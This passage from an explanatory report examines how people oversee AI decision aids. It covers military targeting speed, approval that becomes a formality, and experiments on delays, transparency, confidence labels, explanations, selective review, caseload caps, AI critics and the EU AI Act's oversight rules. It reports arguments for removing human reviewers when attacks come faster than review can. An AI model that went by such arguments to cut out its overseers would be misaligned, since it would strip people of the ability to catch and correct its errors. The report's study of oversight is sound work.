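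None of the witnesses came from the Pentagon or the companies that make the tools, so the hearing is better evidence of what outside experts fear than of how targeting staff work. The concern about limited means of investigation applies whichever side is right. Investigators of the 2021 Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody records what an AI system recommended and why, a later inquiry may be unable to determine whether the system was at fault.

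### The argument that slower forces lose

Supporters of faster decisions reply that review has its own dangers. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that a side that keeps a person at the decision step will be far slower than an enemy that lets machines decide, which is close to Boyd's claim about tempo. The article makes this case mainly for defending computer networks and does not advocate removing people from most decisions.

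The article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021 and below a month in 2025. In 2026 it fell below a week and then below a day. The tracker's projections have it falling below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028.

Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to approve a repair. If attackers need a day to attack, the review uses about 2% of the available time, and removing it would help little. If attackers need an hour, the review uses half the time. If they need a minute, the attack will come before the review is finished. The argument for removing the reviewer is therefore weak at the speeds the tracker reports for 2026 and strong at those it projects for 2028, provided the rest of the repair is fast enough.

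Some military decisions already have to be that fast. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than its directive on autonomous weapons was designed to handle. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive needed updating because of the threat and the lessons of the Iran war. His example was a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch.

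How much time there is for review depends on the target. If an airfield will still be there tomorrow, an extra hour of review does little harm unless the attack depends on striking many targets at once. A missile in flight allows much less time. A commander on the move falls in between, because a delay may mean losing the target. A target list can contain all three kinds, so anyone arguing for speed has to specify what would be lost during the review.

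Some parts of a review are also hard to do quickly. The War on the Rocks article notes that, in British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. In the article's example, the target is an enemy commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire. Killing him may be legal and still end the talks, and finding targets faster does not speed up the judgment about whether to strike.

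### When approval becomes a formality

The Cipher Brief article raises a dilemma about the person who approves an AI's work. The AI saves little time if that person does the whole job again, but there seems to be little point in having them there if they don't.

The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because checking can be much quicker than producing. A planner may need 19 minutes to work out where to divert an aircraft but only one minute to see that the chosen runway is too short. Even a brief check catches some errors. In the invented example, the reviewer with one minute per item caught a quarter of them. But some checks are slow. An officer confirming that a building is still a barracks and has not become a school may need the same recent images and local reports that a careful analyst would have used to identify it.

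The experiment with paid testers suggests that approval can become close to meaningless when requests are frequent and usually harmless. It can't show that this has happened in targeting. Officers have far more training than the testers, and the War on the Rocks article points out that commanders could lose their careers or even their liberty over a wrong decision. But a 97% approval rate could result whether officers had examined every target or none. To tell the difference, a military would need to know how long officers spent on each target and how many wrong targets they caught.

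People can also approve a mistake when no AI is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan, when he commanded an Army Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in the same place. He authorised the snipers and machine-gunners to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he opposes letting machines make such decisions. His experience is a reason not to assume that a decision is safe because a human made it. It is also consistent with his view that AI should inform people, but one case can't show that humans would make better decisions than machines in close combat.

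### Where the saved time goes

Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied seem to have spent most of the time a tool saved them on producing more rather than on checking. Pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5, while the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The company's target encouraged this because it counted merged pull requests, so reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to a developer's own total.

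Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automatic approval mode completed about 25% more pull requests. This also suggests that people use the time they save to produce more, although these users may have been more productive to begin with. The published results of the Air Force's DASH experiments show how much faster crews planned but not what they did with the time they saved.

Some evidence suggests that people redirect their attention instead of withdrawing it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions. Experienced users let the agent work without approving each step, but interrupted it more often than new users did. They may have been watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their time than answering every approval request. However, the number of interruptions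 doesn't measure how many errors they caught or missed.

AI sometimes saves less time than people think. In one study cited by Wu and colleagues, programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying an AI assistant's suggestions. In a trial they also cite, experienced developers believed AI had made them faster, but they took 19% longer with it. That trial used tools from early 2025, and the later company data point to a real gain in output. Most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

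Teams can produce more work and still check it just as thoroughly. Suppose developers have 30 hours a week, and each change takes three hours to write and half an hour for a colleague to review. Each developer can then complete about 8.6 changes a week, including a fair share of the reviewing. If AI cuts the writing time to one hour and reviews still take half an hour, that rises to 20, or 2.3 times as many. Cutting each review to ten minutes as well would raise it to about 26. Keeping the half-hour reviews would require each developer to spend ten hours a week reviewing instead of about four, and the company would need enough people who know the code well enough to review it.

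## Ways to make checking more effective

Developers who spend ten hours a week on code reviews can still miss faults if they read each change expecting it to work. Designers have tried to make people check more critically by changing when a decision aid shows its answer and what appears alongside it. Employers can also change which cases people check and how many.

### Making people think before they see the answer

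In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick judgement and make people reason about the case. Medicine has long used similar methods, such as asking doctors to rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. With the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. With the forcing designs, they had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

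| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Photographs the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With the forcing designs, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 64%. But on the photographs the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether a wait works better than a button.

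With a forcing design, people caught more of the AI's errors but their overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that they did worse when the AI was right. On photographs the AI got right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. These are rough estimates from the rounded averages in the table. If they are correct, a forcing design adds 19 percentage points to accuracy when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, it would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. A forcing design could still be worthwhile where accepting an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

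People tended to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes with the systems they liked and trusted more, so an employer who chooses a design by user satisfaction may choose a bad one. People who enjoy demanding thought also improved more than others. When the AI was wrong, they went from 2% to 11% correct on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Other people went from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

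An extra thirty seconds per case would cut the capacity of the reviewer in the earlier queue example from 12 items an hour to 10.9, so if 11 arrived every hour, the reviewer would never catch up. Asking people for their own answer first also takes time, as Swaroop and colleagues found.

### Delays that people use

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, gave people simple visual recognition tasks and varied how quickly an algorithm offered advice. When the advice came more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, they often said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. This is evidence that a delay can help people judge how good an algorithm is overall, which is a different problem from finding a good algorithm's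 occasional mistakes.

People in that study could work on a task while they waited, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has nothing to check until the answer arrives. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that paused for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of each answer. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, only five described using it, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions. Another 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

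In a study by Tan and colleagues, people who waited 2 seconds for a model's answers rated them as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 (6.11), even though every group used the same model. The groups' trust in the information did not differ significantly. The researchers did not measure whether people who waited longer caught more errors.

A delay can also make an aid seem worse. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić et al., 2020) found that people trusted algorithms less when they responded slowly. People expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so they don't take a slow response as a sign of care. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the fastest system but not the slowest. In all these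 cases, people's opinion of an aid changed for reasons unrelated to whether its answer was right.

The way text appears on screen can also affect how people judge it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site sometimes streamed a new answer as the model wrote it and sometimes showed a stored one all at once. The 265 texts that appeared both ways won 57% of decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters also called them incorrect more often when they were shown all at once.

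Among streamed answers, a longer wait did not detectably improve an answer's chance of winning. Each doubling of the wait made people 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. People can test an answer by asking follow-up questions, so a pause meant to encourage scrutiny could reduce it.

A delay therefore seems most promising when people can use it to examine the case. A baggage screener, for example, could look at the X-ray for five seconds before the aid's verdict appears. Designers can also reserve the extra time for doubtful cases. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time when the AI was less confident. They reported that this, together with an explanation, improved decisions when the AI had low confidence and was wrong.

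### Showing how the aid reached its answer

Designers can also show people the aid's reasoning, which researchers call transparency. In Tatasciore and Loft's task, participants chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each mission. They compared travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and allowed for conditions such as rain. A basic display showed how heavily the aid weighted each factor. A fuller one also showed how it had calculated the scores. A person could then notice, for example, that the calculation left out rain shown on the map along a vehicle's route.

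People used the advice more accurately and trusted the aid more with the fuller display. But the display did not reduce the harm from cutting the time limit from 25 seconds to 12, probably because comparing a calculation with a map takes time.

The fuller display also seems to protect less against wrong advice than its overall results suggest. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that in two earlier experiments, including Tatasciore and Loft's, most of the gain came from people accepting correct advice more often. Transparency may therefore do more to prevent needless overruling than to help people notice errors.

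The gain is not reliable either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people decide for each mission whether to open the fuller display. They opened it on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but were no more accurate than when they had no choice. In these experiments, always showing the fuller display sped up decisions without making them more accurate. However, the team's pooled analysis of its work did find a benefit to accuracy.

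Operators may rely on an aid's displayed reasoning instead of checking its advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. They did so less often when the aid showed more of its reasoning, and their decisions were no more accurate. They verified more often when the stakes of a wrong decision were higher.

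### Confidence labels

An aid that indicates how likely it is to be wrong could help people decide which recommendations to spend time checking. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the aid labeled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

The labels had no overall effect on accuracy. When the aid was less confident, students took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and correct. In signal detection terms, the labels mainly changed how much evidence students needed before they agreed.

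Rejecting doubtful advice without checking it can be worse than following it. Suppose an aid recommends one of two vehicles on each mission. It is highly confident on half the missions, when it is right 90% of the time, and somewhat confident on the other half, when it is right 60% of the time. A person who always follows the aid is right 75% of the time. A person who picks the other vehicle whenever the aid is only somewhat confident is right 65% of the time, because the other vehicle is the right choice on only 40% of those missions. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an icing study by McGuirl and Sarter in which information about an aid's confidence reduced pilots' automation bias, but many pilots simply disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low.

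### Explanations and sources

Language models can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

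The explanations did not improve accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase across the explanation groups came when the AI's prediction was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy result.

Explanations helped much more in one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5% and corrected 27.5% of its errors. Those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5% and corrected 47.5%. They still missed more than half of the errors, and each group had only 20 people.

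The same team found no significant benefit from explanations on visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer to a puzzle raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate (48.8%).

One plausible reason for the difference is that a reader can compare each step of a written argument with the text of a logic question, but an explanation of a visual puzzle may still leave the person to work out the pattern. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) supports this idea. In five maze experiments with 731 people, participants accepted fewer wrong AI answers when given explanations that made checking much easier than solving the maze.

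Showing sources can serve the same purpose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources. For an intelligence officer reading about a ship's cargo, a link to the original manifest would probably be more useful than a paragraph on why the conclusion is sound, but only if the officer had time to open it.

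### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If reviewers can't examine every case properly, an organisation can let the aid decide the easy cases and send the rest to reviewers. Suppose an aid makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer has 1,000 minutes. As in the earlier example of skimming, the reviewer catches 26% of errors with one minute per case and 73% with five minutes.

| Cases reviewed | Minutes per case | Errors among them | Errors caught |
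|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 13 |
| 200 at random | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| The 200 the aid is least sure of | 5 | 35 | 26 |

The last row assumes that the least certain fifth of the cases contains 70% of the errors. With these detection rates, selective review beats skimming everything if that fifth contains more than about 35% of the errors. But selective review misses the other 15 errors, which occur in cases where the aid reported high confidence. A planning tool with no cloud constraint, for example, would report as much confidence in its bad plans as in its good ones. An organisation therefore also needs to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases to learn how often the aid is wrong in them.

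Cohen, Feng and colleagues calculated how selective review would have affected accuracy on their visual puzzles. Their rule took the AI's answer when its first choice was clearly ahead of its second, and the person's answer otherwise. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The whole gain came from stopping people overruling correct AI answers. The share of the AI's errors that people corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The researchers applied the rule to existing answers, so it still needs a test with new participants.

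The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in real breast screening. Using it to choose which mammograms needed a second radiologist reduced the number of readings by 44%. To check whether radiologists were missing more cancers, the team also counted those that doctors diagnosed between screenings. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. The trial found no sign that the lighter workload led to more missed cancers. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that it would be safe to leave any of them to the AI alone.

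In a German breast cancer screening programme, AI software marked some images as normal. If a radiologist judged an image harmless but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) compared 260,739 women whose radiologists used the software with 202,355 whose radiologists did not. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use it, which may explain some of the difference, although the researchers adjusted for this.

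The alert comes after the radiologist has made their own judgement, and it takes extra time only when the radiologist and the system disagree. It can't help when both miss the same cancer.

### Combining judgements by formula

People often weigh an aid's advice badly, so a computer could combine the two judgements for them. Suppose an officer gives a probability p that a track is hostile and an aid gives a probability q. If hostile and friendly tracks are equally common and the two judgements are independent, the combined odds that the track is hostile are

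[p / (1 − p)] × [q / (1 − q)]

If the officer's estimate that the track is hostile is 60% and the aid's is 10%, the combined odds are 1.5 × 0.11, or about 0.17, which is a 14% chance. If the officer's estimate is 95% instead, the odds are about 2.1, or a 68% chance. The combined estimate is closer to the aid's when the officer is unsure and closer to the officer's when the officer is nearly certain.

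Probabilities are essential, because with only yes-or-no answers the formula would always give the answer of the more accurate of the two. The probabilities also have to be realistic. An officer who says 95% but is right only 70% of the time will shift the result too far toward their own answer.

Combining judgements works best when people and machines make different mistakes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, mainly because doctors often had the right diagnosis when the models did not, and vice versa.

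This method saves no human time, because someone must judge every case without help. It also makes responsibility less clear. An air-defence officer who answers for a decision to fire may be unwilling to let a formula overrule a judgement of "friendly".

### Limiting how much one person reviews

Employers can protect checking time by capping the number of cases per person. US rules limit each laboratory worker who screens cervical smears and similar samples to 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours, which leaves an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide.

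Some laboratories use machines that pick out the parts of a slide most worth examining. Under guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, a slide counts as half a slide of work if the worker looks only at the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if the worker then examines the whole slide as well. A similar system for checking code could give more weight to a change that affects security than to a corrected spelling mistake.

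A cap can ensure that people have enough time on average, but not that they use it well. It may also be too high. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using these machines average no more than 70 slides per worker per day. A cap also creates a backlog unless the employer hires more reviewers or produces less. There seems to be little experimental evidence on caps for people who review AI output.

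### Critiques written by AI

An organisation can use a second AI to point out possible faults instead of slowing the flow of work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people who read a model's critiques spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. OpenAI reported that people who used it outperformed people without it 60% of the time. Both teams worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in the result.

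The code critic also reported faults that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. When most work is sound, false alarms can outnumber real faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, and a critic flags 80% of those and 20% of the sound ones. It raises 40 true alarms and 190 false ones. At two minutes per item, a reviewer can check all the flagged items in under eight hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. But 83% of the flags are false, and a reviewer who gets used to dismissing them may dismiss a true one.

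A specific critique is easier to check than a general warning. An officer can verify "this runway is 300 metres too short" in a few seconds, but would have to search the whole plan to check "this plan may be risky". But if the critic uses the same faulty runway data as the planning tool, it will probably miss the error too.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, which the act mentions by name.

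According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as air defence and targeting. Article 14 also does not apply directly to aircraft or airport security equipment, which have their own EU rules.

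Article 14's requirement to make overseers aware of automation bias is modest. Students who had seen an aid fail checked it more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but Article 14 does not require overseers to have that experience. It also sets no minimum time per decision, maximum caseload or share of errors that overseers must catch. Because oversight must suit the risks and the context, a regulator could argue that five seconds per case is too little, but employers have no figure to follow.

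The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The act's introductory text adds that this should not cause unnecessary delays. Neither passage specifies how long each person should look, or whether they should judge the faces before seeing the machine's result. Two people who each spend two seconds on a match the machine has proposed could easily make the same mistake.
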